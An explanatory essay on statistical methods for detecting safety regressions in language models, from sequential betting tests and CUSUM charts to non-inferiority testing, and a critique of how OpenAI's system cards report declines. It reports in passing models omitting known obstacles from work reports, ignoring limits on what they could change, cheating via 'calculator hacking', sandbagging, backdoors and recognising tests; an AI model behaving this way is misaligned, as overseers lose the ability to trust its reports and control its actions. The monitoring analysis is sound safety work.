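A model can keep its capabilities and still refuse less often, so capability benchmarks can't replace safety tests. Capability is easier to measure, because its benchmarks have thousands of questions with definite answers, while safety sets often have a few hundred prompts and need a grader. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and compression method. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary text stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer who tested refusals only after seeing a drop in quality would have approved all nine.

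The same mismatch can occur in medicine. According to *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B lost only 1.7% of its accuracy on medical exam questions, the smallest loss among the models tested, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37% to 31%. Kaya found that even a rounding error half the size of the real one reduced Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 6 points, though it hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

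A precise capability result is therefore weak evidence about refusals, however small its p-value. A team can apply the exact test to 200 safety prompts, but it will have perhaps a dozen flips to work with, whereas the comparison that detected a 0.79-point fall in Llama 8B had two thousand.

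## Testing continuously with a set tolerance for change

A paired test on 200 prompts gives one verdict, after the last prompt, but a team monitoring a released system gets results one at a time and wants to act as soon as they look bad. Every time the team repeats an ordinary test, it adds another chance of a false alarm, as happened in Marginlab's daily comparisons. When Li repeated a standard test after every new score, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Sequential tests avoid this problem, and many recent ones treat evidence as winnings from a bet.

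### Betting that the system has become worse

An imaginary gambler starts with wealth of 1 and bets that the system has degraded. Before each result, the gambler assigns a factor to each possible outcome, and the test then multiplies the wealth by the factor for the outcome that occurs. No factor may be negative, and the expected factor must be at most 1 if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to profit when the system is healthy. If the system has degraded, a well-chosen bet makes the wealth grow exponentially. The test raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate, so a 5% rate gives a threshold of 20.

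The guarantee comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If nothing has changed, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose that the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. For a healthy system, every factor averages at most 1, so the average wealth at the moment of stopping is also at most 1. If more than 5% of healthy systems reached 20, those cases alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The 5% limit covers all the checks together, so a team can check after every result and stop early or keep going, without choosing a sample size. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), a review of these methods, adds that the reason for stopping doesn't matter either, so a team may stop because it has run out of money.

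Suppose a developer accepts that a model fails on 2% of dangerous requests and fears that the rate has risen to 6%. (All figures for this example, including those for Wald's test and the CUSUM chart, are the author's arithmetic.) When there is only one feared alternative, the fastest-growing bet is the likelihood ratio of the feared rate to the accepted one:

factor for a failure: 0.06 / 0.02 = 3

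factor for a pass: 0.94 / 0.98 ≈ 0.96

At a true failure rate of 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1, and at any lower rate it is below 1. Three failures and seven passes bring the wealth to 27 × 0.959⁷ ≈ 20.2, so three failures in the first ten responses trigger the alarm. The whole rule can be written as a small table of such cases. If the third failure comes on the eleventh response, for example, the wealth is 19.3 and testing continues.

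| Number of failures | Alarm if they all occur within the first |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 responses |
| 4 | 37 responses |
| 5 | 64 responses |
| 6 | 92 responses |
| 7 | 119 responses |
| 8 | 147 responses |

At a true rate of 6%, the logarithm of the wealth rises by an average of 0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln 0.959 ≈ 0.0267 per response. Dividing ln 20 by this figure gives an estimated average of roughly 110 responses for the wealth to reach 20. The real average is nearer 125, because the wealth usually jumps past 20. This overshoot also lowers the false-alarm rate from the nominal 5% to about 3.5%.

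A conventional test that checks the results only once would need 131 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise, and would raise the alarm at six failures. At the 131st response, the betting test requires eight failures because it allows the team to check the results at any time. But it detects a severe decline much sooner, after only about 20 responses if the failure rate has risen to 20%.

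### When the bet is wrong

A bet on 6% is poor at detecting smaller rises. If the true rate is 4%, the test takes about 760 responses to raise an alarm. If the rate is below about 3.7%, the wealth tends to shrink, so the test will probably never detect the decline in safety, even if the rate is well above the accepted 2%.

The gambler can hedge by dividing the initial stake among several feared rates, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures. With a third of the stake on each of 4%, 6% and 12%, the gambler always has at least a third of what the 6% bet alone would have earned. Splitting the stake delays the alarm by at most about 40 responses if the true rate is 6%, and cuts the wait from 760 responses to about 520 if it is 4%. The gambler can also base each bet on earlier results, as long as it is fixed before the next result arrives. Staking everything on one outcome is a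 mistake, because wealth that falls to zero can never recover, however strong the later evidence.

In the simple example, the wealth is a likelihood ratio, so a team can use it in the rule for deciding when to roll back. Suppose that one update in a hundred causes a rise from 2% to 6%, and that a rollback is worthwhile once the probability of degradation reaches 10%. The team should then roll back when the wealth reaches 11, before the formal alarm at 20. This doesn't work for every betting test. Ramdas and colleagues warn that the wealth no longer matches a Bayesian likelihood ratio when "nothing has changed" covers many possible distributions, as it does in a test with a tolerance.

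### Wald's test and CUSUM charts

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, multiplies the same likelihood ratios. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) points out that the test depends on the same property of the wealth as Ville's result, although Wald didn't present it that way. Wald's test adds a lower limit, at which it accepts the system and stops. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, the limits are about 16 and 0.21, and 38 passes in a row are enough for acceptance. This suits a decision about whether to release an update, but not a product that could degrade after the test ends.

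The betting test can run indefinitely, but its wealth shrinks while the system is healthy. After 500 responses with ten failures, the wealth is about 0.00008. If the failure rate then rises to 6%, the wealth must first recover from those losses, so the alarm takes about 465 responses instead of 110.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the gambler begin a round with less than 1:

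new value = max(old value, 1) × factor

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain the chart as a set of bets. A new gambler with wealth of 1 joins at every response, in case the change happened then, and the chart tracks the wealth of the richest gambler. The related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the wealth of all the gamblers. Both methods need little memory because they only have to store the latest value, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes for CUSUM.

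The chart's guarantee is weaker. With an alarm limit of 1/α, the average number of responses before a false alarm is at least 1/α, so a limit of 20 guarantees an average of only 20. A team might choose a limit of 1,000 instead, but detecting a 6% failure rate would then take about 260 responses. Even with the higher limit, a chart that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm, whereas Ville's inequality limits the betting test's chance of ever raising one. *E-detectors* (2022) extended the CUSUM guarantee to cases in which the distributions before and after the change are not fully known. The betting test is better for a single update with a known date, and a CUSUM chart is better for a product whose supplier may change it on any day.

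### An audit of behavioural shift

All these calculations assume a known accepted failure rate and a simple pass or fail. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) presents a test that needs neither. The test is meant for developers who keep training a model after its safety tests, and for regulators who have certified a model and can only send it prompts.

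The auditor gives each prompt to the baseline version and the current version. A grader then gives each answer a behaviour score between 0 and 1. In the toxicity experiments, this was the output of Perspective API, a tool that estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. If the baseline's answer scores b and the current version's answer scores b′, the wealth is multiplied by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

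Here φ is a small neural network that converts a score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than one half, so the factor is always positive. If the two versions have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the gambler can't expect to win. The network learns from earlier batches which scores have become more or less common, and the gambler uses it to bet on the next batch. The bet is fair because the network has not been trained on that batch. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) had already developed bets of this kind for comparing two sources of data.

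The distance between the two behaviours is the largest average difference that any permitted network could find:

D = max over φ of the average of [φ(b) − φ(b′)]

The tolerance ε is the largest distance the auditor accepts. If D is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the factor averages at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies. Setting ε = 0 tests for any change at all, which Richter and colleagues call the exact test.

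### Toxicity and translation

To evaluate the exact test, the researchers trained away the safety behaviour of three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, saving ten altered copies of each. They compared each copy with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts and a 5% false-alarm limit. For Llama 3, the test detected even the copies closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for copies that had changed more.

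To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% for all three. They also checked the ten altered copies of Llama 3, with 24 runs each. Nine gave no false alarms and one gave two (8%), which is well within chance. When they repeated the conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch, it gave four false alarms in 72 runs, compared with one for the betting test (counted here from the reported rates). The difference is in the expected direction, but 72 runs are too few to prove much.

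The next experiment allowed some change, up to a limit ε. The researchers trained Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation or writing code, and all five versions became more toxic on average. The strictest ε, 0.0038, was the measured distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature. The loosest, 0.076, was the distance between Llama 3 and a copy that someone had trained to refuse less. With ε at 0.0038, the test detected all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. It detected a version less often as ε rose towards that version's estimated distance from the original.

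One version, which had learned gender classification, commonsense classification and translation, exceeded the 5% false-alarm limit. At two values of ε above its estimated distance, three of 24 runs raised the alarm. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three alarms. The probability of three or more is 11.6% (author's arithmetic), and they tested five versions at many tolerances, so one such excess is not surprising. The alarms may even have been correct, because the true distance may have been above ε. The estimated distance comes from a network trained on limited data, which tends to miss part of the difference. In a separate check on two of the altered copies, the estimate was still rising when the researchers ran out of prompts.

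For translation, the researchers set ε to 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3's results with a plain prompt and its results with a prompt that included worked examples. The worked examples raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and detected a difference after only 100 samples in nearly all of the 32 runs.

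The same method gave a different result for larger models. Worked examples improved Llama 3 70B's score so much, from 0.079 to 0.121, that ε was 0.0604, more than eight times the earlier value. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, and none of the ten runs found a difference between it and Llama without the examples within 600 samples. The test worked as designed, but an auditor who sets ε from a supposedly harmless change will tolerate any other change of that size, including a harmful one.

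### A tolerance that is looser than it looks

When each answer simply passes or fails, D is easy to interpret. It equals 2q times the difference between the two failure rates, so if q is close to one half, an ε of 0.04 stands for a difference of about four percentage points. (The figures in this part are the author's arithmetic.)

However, the test may not detect a rise of six points at that tolerance. The wealth grows in the long run only if the average logarithm of the factor is positive. Dividing by e^ε subtracts ε from that average. The bet adds less than D, because a loss lowers the logarithm by more than an equal gain raises it. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 8% and the two versions fail independently. The best possible bet then adds about 0.02 per prompt and the division subtracts 0.04, so the wealth shrinks. The failure rate must rise to about 12% before the wealth tends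 to grow.

Richter and colleagues guarantee that the test eventually detects every change larger than ε, provided the network learns well enough. When ε is above zero, no network can meet that condition for a change like this one. The limit on false alarms still holds, but a developer who reads ε as the largest decline that can go undetected will be too confident.

A different bet avoids the problem. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, subtract the tolerance δ inside the bet. In its simplest form, for a decline, the factor is

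1 + λ × (Z − δ)

where Z is 1 for a flip for the worse, −1 for a flip for the better and 0 otherwise, as in the paired test. The stake λ can be as small as necessary, and with a small enough stake the wealth tends to grow for any decline larger than δ. For the rise from 2% to 8% with a tolerance of four points, a single test of this kind would reach 20 after about 1,300 prompts. That is slow, but the audit with e^ε would probably never get there.

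### What an alarm does not establish

The audit detects change in either direction. Aya was the better translator, but it set off the alarm as readily as a much worse one might have. Making a model less toxic would also set it off. An auditor who cares only about increases in toxicity could restrict φ to networks whose output falls as toxicity rises, so that only a shift towards toxic answers counts as evidence of change. Otherwise, someone has to check after each alarm which way the scores moved.

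The result also depends on the grader, though random errors are not a serious problem. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually detected the altered models as often as before. A grader that is uniformly too strict also does little harm, because it marks both versions. But the test can't detect a change that doesn't affect the grader's scores, and if the score is only loosely related to the behaviour being monitored, something else may set off an alarm. The researchers say deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) are still hard to score from a prompt and its answer.

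The tests are likely to miss faults with rare triggers. Richter and colleagues acknowledge this for backdoors, which are hidden instructions that make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 2,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including it (author's arithmetic).

ε measures how well a small network can tell two sets of scores apart, not how harmful the difference is. A slight increase in rudeness across all answers could produce the same distance as a few additional threats of violence. The researchers' reference points, such as a new temperature setting, show how much a model's scores vary for reasons that seem harmless, but not how much variation would be dangerous. An auditor could instead measure the distance to a version with a known fault, for instance one that complies with an extra 1% of serious requests,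 and set ε well below that distance. Testing several behaviours at once is harder still, because the test has only one overall tolerance. The researchers suggest separate tests with a Bonferroni correction.

### Newer tests for updates and live products

Later methods address some of these gaps, although their experiments mostly concern capability or answer quality rather than refusals. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) tests only for an increase in errors. It raises an alarm if the new version makes more errors than the old one, or issues a certificate if any increase is smaller than the tolerance, ε. An update that changes 1% of a model's outputs can't raise the error rate by more than one percentage point, so with a tolerance of two points no one has to label anything. If the versions disagree more often, people label a sample of the disagreements.

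In replayed tests on 785 pairs of models, the test certified 56% of harmless updates without any labels. Updates that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled inputs regardless of whether the two versions disagreed. The test detected 98.6% of real regressions and raised no false alarms. A decline smaller than ε can legitimately lead to either verdict, so a developer must decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm about a tiny loss. The guarantees don't cover open-ended text that a grader must judge. The method suits a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels, but not a chatbot, because two versions of a chatbot seldom word an answer identically.

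Zhou, Xie and Liu's method classifies an update as improved, worsened or within the tolerance. A cheap language-model grader predicts the result for every prompt, and people label prompts one at a time to correct it. They label some prompts on which the grader is confident, as well as those on which it is unsure, which are the ones usually recommended for labelling. If the grader is 99% confident that only the new version is right, but is wrong, the rare label that reveals the error gets a large weight. The gambler's wealth must never become negative, so every bet has to stay small in case such a label appears. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same constraint when some test questions are rarely used. Zhou, Xie and Liu's method needed fewer labels than the alternatives on two question-answering datasets. With the usual allocation, the number of labels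 needed rose as the grader's accuracy improved from 93.3% to 99.9%.

Li found that betting tests, like other tests, can miss local faults. In a simulation, answers became less helpful in only one topic, and the cheap grader couldn't detect the change. A single monitor for all topics never detected it, even when an expensive grader checked 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it, even with a Bonferroni correction. Li also compared his betting test for changes in the grader with a Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to CUSUM. He had to calibrate the detector on 60 streams with no change to keep false alarms rare, but the betting test needed no such calibration. On one of two datasets, the betting test detected a real change of grading model in 97% of runs, and the Page–Hinkley detector did so in 8%.

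These comparisons mostly use stored data. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues worked with notes from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco. The scribe drafts clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Its supplier had updated the model and the old version was no longer running, so the researchers used 30 earlier notes as the baseline. In separate checks, they found that 30 notes were enough to keep false alarms under control. For cases where users' inputs are also changing, *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proposes testing instead whether a model's error rate has passed a fixed limit.

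The monitor had to learn what to look for in the scribe's notes. One version learned from numerical representations of the text, and another used a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions, such as whether a draft contained unnecessary information. Both raised the alarm sooner than monitors with a measure fixed in advance. The numerical version was faster because the update had altered the whole structure of the notes, but the hospital's staff found the questions more useful for deciding what to do. The answers showed that doctors were restructuring the drafts and deleting redundant material less often. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said that its notes had improved, so the alarm was correct but gave no reason to roll back the update.

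## OpenAI's system cards and declines called not statistically significant

Every test described so far requires the number of prompts, and a test with a tolerance also requires the largest acceptable decline. OpenAI published neither for the main safety scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. These scores appear in its system cards, the main public record of whether a new OpenAI model has become less safe. OpenAI released the models despite several declines reported in the cards.

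### What the score measures

OpenAI's main score, not_unsafe, is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's policy for a category such as harassment or self-harm, so a useless but harmless answer passes. Other language models grade the responses, as OpenAI explained in its October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations.

OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts because its models had scored close to full marks on an older set, which left little room to measure progress. It built the new set from real conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these as typically very long conversations that already contain bad responses from past models. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that one in five ordinary answers breaks the policy. OpenAI was still using hard prompts a year later,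 according to its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

This way of choosing prompts favours new versions. A set built around the failures of old models has many prompts that those models handle badly and few that only the new model would fail. It works well for checking whether OpenAI has fixed a known weakness, but it may miss a new one.

### The declines that OpenAI named

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 in two versions, Instant, which is fast, and Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The table lists the main declines OpenAI named. The mental health test covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

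| Version | Test | Predecessor's score | GPT-5.1's score | Change in the share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | Mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 | 5.6% to 11.7% |
| Instant | Emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| Instant | Sexual content | 0.951 | 0.917 | 4.9% to 8.3% |
| Thinking | Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | 18.5% to 25.3% |
| Thinking | Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | 11.7% to 16.1% |
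| Thinking | Self-harm prompts with images | 0.976 | 0.936 | 2.4% to 6.4% |

OpenAI described both versions as comparable in safety to their predecessors and called most of these declines slight or light. The declines look larger in the last column, where Instant's failures on mental health doubled and its failures on emotional reliance nearly quadrupled. OpenAI pointed out that Instant still beat the August 2025 version on every test. But OpenAI had replaced that version in October, so the October version was the right baseline for a decision about users in November.

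OpenAI also named "disallowed sexual content" as a category in which Thinking had declined. The general score for sexual content fell by 1.1 points, while the score for sexual content involving minors fell by 5.2 points, from 0.953 to 0.901. Readers who skipped the table would have missed the more serious decline.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes the model as generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking, with significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent crime. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, gives scores for four successive models. The table starts with the categories in which GPT-5.5 fell furthest below GPT-5.4.

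| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 | −7.5 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | −7.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 | −2.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.916 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 | −2.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.8 |
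| Non-violent crime | 0.990 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.7 |
| Violent crime | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 | +0.8 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 | +1.5 |
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 | +3.2 |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories but higher than GPT-5.1 in seven. OpenAI again called the new model on par with its predecessor and wrote that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". "Most" implies that at least one decline was significant, but OpenAI didn't say which. The scores for extremism and hate both fell by 7.5 points. Of the two, OpenAI explained only the hate score, in a footnote.

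Scores from different cards can't be joined into one series. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.930 on violence in the November card and 0.800 in the April card. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in one card and 0.688 in another published 16 days later. OpenAI warns that values for older models may vary slightly, but these differences are larger than any decline it named. The prompts, the grader or the model behind the name must have changed. OpenAI rescores the older models for each card, which makes comparisons within one card much more reliable.

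OpenAI published its newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They had also become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

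### How many prompts were there?

Neither the GPT-5.5 card nor the GPT-5.1 card gives sample sizes for the not_unsafe scores, though the GPT-5.5 card gives them for many of its other tests, such as 350 questions on virology and 108 on laboratory protocols. OpenAI also does not name the significance test it used or state the significance level.

The scores themselves rule out some sample sizes. If every prompt gets one pass or fail, a score of 0.925 requires at least 40 prompts, of which 37 pass. The next possible sizes are 53, 67 and 80. (All the figures in this part are the author's arithmetic.)

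Out of 40 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed three and GPT-5.4 failed none. The exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.12, which is not significant. But the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.5's failure rate runs from about 3% to 20%, so the result is compatible with a model that fails on one extremist request in five. The result is also up to 8.5 times as likely if the failure rate has risen as it is if both versions fail equally often. Someone who had put the chance that safety had declined at 10% could reasonably raise it to as much as 49%.

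With so few prompts, a reassuring result was likely from the start. The test needs at least five flips to reach the 5% level, so it would have detected a true rise in the failure rate from 0% to 7.5% only 18% of the time.

The same two scores mean something quite different in a larger test.

| Prompts | Failures by GPT-5.5 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 53 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 67 | 5 | 0.03 |
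| 93 | 7 | 0.008 |
| 200 | 15 | 0.00003 |

Whether the decline in the extremism score was significant therefore depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI didn't publish. The extremism scores in the November card, 0.922, 0.978 and 0.989, are possible with a set of 90 prompts but not with a smaller one. If the April set was about as large, the decline was probably real. The sets for different categories also seem to differ in size. All five models in the November card scored either 0.966 or 1.000 on personal data, which is what one failure or none would give in a set of 29 prompts. These inferences fail if OpenAI averaged several answers to each prompt. They would be unnecessary if OpenAI added the number of prompts to the table.

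### Showing that a version is no worse

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, so a new version usually passes if the sample is small. This gives a developer who wants to release a model a reason to test it less.

A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to compare a new treatment with an established one, begins with the opposite assumption. It assumes that the new version is worse by at least a margin fixed in advance, and the developer has to find evidence against that. If d is the observed fall in the pass rate and SE is its standard error, the version passes at the 5% level when

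d + 1.645 × SE < margin

A small sample makes SE large, so the version fails. The developer then has a reason to test more.

An equivalence test requires evidence that a score has neither fallen nor risen by as much as the margin. This suits a change that should alter nothing, such as a move to new servers. It is usually too strict for a safety score, since nobody needs to block a version for refusing dangerous requests more often. It can be useful for harmless requests, where a shift in either direction may be unwelcome.

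The next table shows how the ordinary test and the non-inferiority test can disagree, with a margin of 3 points. The intervals are 90% intervals, which leave 5% at each end. (The figures in this part are the author's arithmetic.)

| Prompts per version | Pass rates, old and new | Interval for the fall, in points | Significant fall? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% and 94% | −4.3 to 6.3 | No | No |
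| 2,000 | 95% and 94% | −0.2 to 2.2 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 95% and 94% | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 95% and 90% | 3.1 to 6.9 | Yes | No |

A system card that reported only significance would show the first two rows as the same, although the first is compatible with a fall of 6 points and the second rules out a fall of even 3. In the third row, the fall is real but smaller than the largest fall the developer had agreed to accept.

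Suppose that both versions truly pass 95% of prompts. For an 80% chance of demonstrating non-inferiority with a 3-point margin, the developer needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 650

prompts per version. An equivalence test needs about 900. If both versions answer the same prompts and get different results on only 5% of them, pairing cuts the 650 to about 340. The requirement also depends on the true change. A version that is really one point better needs only about 330 prompts without pairing, while one that is a point worse needs about 1,600, even though a one-point fall is within the margin.

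The obvious objections are cost and delay, and they are stronger when there are many categories to test, as with GPT-5.5, which had nine. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, an unchanged version has only a 13% chance of passing all nine. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,600 prompts per version in each category, or some 29,000 responses. Writing that many good prompts for something as rare as extremist recruitment would be hard, and people would have to check at least some of the grading.

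OpenAI is large enough that running and grading the responses isn't a serious obstacle. Its researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations for one paper on predicting safety. Good prompts are scarcer, but the company can reuse a set for many releases. Delay matters less if a failed test doesn't automatically block the release. OpenAI could release the version to a small group while it runs more prompts, or demand strict proof only in the categories where a failure would do the most harm.

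Choosing a margin takes judgment, because nothing in statistics makes 3 points right and 4 wrong. But a significance test also has a margin, usually unstated, which is the smallest decline it would probably detect. With a few dozen prompts that may be 20 points, which nobody would choose openly. A limit on declines in refusals would be no more arbitrary than one OpenAI set elsewhere in the same card. It decided in advance that a 30% jump in a biochemistry score between models would call for further investigation, and GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points.

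The effect on the public of a 3-point fall on unusually difficult prompts is harder to judge. To choose the margin sensibly, a developer needs to know how scores on those prompts relate to behaviour in real use.

### When the grader is wrong

In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the low hate score to requests to translate hateful text. The grader counted the translations as unsafe, but OpenAI's policy allows them. Testing more prompts of the same kind would have made the false alarm more convincing, because the grader would have repeated the error.

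The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The older models presumably received the same requests, so GPT-5.5 may have translated more of them than GPT-5.4 did. That would be a real change in behaviour, though not a violation. OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores for either model, so it is unclear whether the scores would still show a decline with the translations excluded.

A grader also makes errors that nobody notices. Let r be the true share of unsafe responses, m the share of those that the grader misses, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly fails. The measured failure rate is

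r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f

Suppose the grader misses 20% of unsafe responses (m) and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones (f). If the true rate of unsafe responses rises from 2% to 6%, the measured rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%. The grader's errors shrink a 4-point rise to 3 points and add noise. To detect the rise with 80% power, the developer needs about 1,010 prompts per version, compared with 290 if the grader were perfect (author's arithmetic).

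Checking only the disappointing scores introduces bias because it removes false failures from the new version's results but misses harmful responses that the grader passed. A fairer check would have people review a random sample of passes and failures from both versions without knowing which version produced each response.

OpenAI investigates some declines and sometimes concludes that they are real. GPT-5.4's score fell on tests of whether a monitoring model can detect misconduct by reading another model's written reasoning. After a manual review, OpenAI concluded that much of the fall probably came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader, and it withdrew two of the tests until it could repair them. A similar review for GPT-5.5 confirmed a real decline on some health questions, where the model chose the patient's own diagnosis more often than its reasoning suggested.

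OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before it had explained another apparent decline. In replayed conversations, the model seemed to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details was causing false positives, and promised to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi argues that a developer without time to investigate has to assume the worst. This rule is too strict for a minor fault, but like a non-inferiority test, it requires the developer to show that the decline isn't real.

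### Hard prompts, replayed conversations and live use

OpenAI also takes online measurements during A/B tests, but serious failures are so rare in ordinary use that small tests have wide error margins. The GPT-5.1 card compares the two methods for mental health and emotional reliance.

| Version and topic | Hard prompts | Early online measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | Worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
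| Thinking, mental health | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Instant, emotional reliance | Worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | Worse | Better, high confidence |

The two methods agree in two of the four cases. Both may be right in the last row, because a model can improve on ordinary conversations while getting worse on the most difficult ones. For a person in a crisis, the result on hard prompts may matter more than the average over everyone else. OpenAI committed to investigating emotional reliance further.

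Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has used a third method. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes personal details, deletes the last response and has the new model write a replacement, which a grader then checks. Using this method, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break the harassment policy before any other safeguard acted. On the hard prompts the figure was 17.8%, about 300 times as high. At the lower rate, detecting a 50% increase would take roughly 110,000 responses per version (author's arithmetic), so small A/B tests reveal little.

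In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether hard prompts or replayed conversations better predict what happens after release. They studied four releases of GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their predictions before looking at the results, and for the earlier releases they analyzed stored data retrospectively. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of these cases, and the replayed conversations did so in twelve.

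The hard prompts were right in seven of 13 cases, which is about what chance would produce. With so few cases, though, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 29% to 77%. Both methods judged the same cases, so the paired test applies. It gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03 if the hard prompts also failed in the one case that the replays got wrong, and 0.06 if they didn't (author's arithmetic). The replays are probably more accurate than the hard prompts, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

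Replays are much less reliable for exact rates. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. Averaged over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the method did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was most useful where the rate changed a lot, which is where a rollback is most likely to be justified.

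A more basic limitation of the study is that the same kind of grader judged both the replays and the live conversations. If it misses a certain kind of harm in both, the prediction will look accurate even though both figures are too low. The replays also stop after one response, so they can't show how a user would react to it. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

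Replaying past sessions can reveal faults that a general set of hard prompts doesn't cover. OpenAI replayed its own staff's programming sessions and found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4. In some situations, GPT-5.5 was significantly more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what it could change, or start work when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehavior was of low severity, and the rate of serious cases was 0.01% for both models, so the finding did not by itself justify withholding GPT-5.5.

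Hard prompts are still necessary because a random sample of conversations, however large, may contain no request for help with a terrorist attack. Developers can sensibly use replays to estimate how often ordinary faults occur, hard prompts to check how the system handles rare and dangerous requests, and online measurements after release to correct both.

### Models that recognise the test

A hard prompt may also look like a test to the model. OpenAI described this problem on 3 December 2026 in *How we measure alignment*. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises the main finding, that models get better at detecting tests with each generation, and a setting that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Typical clues are inconsistent replies from software tools, invented data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke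 a particular action.

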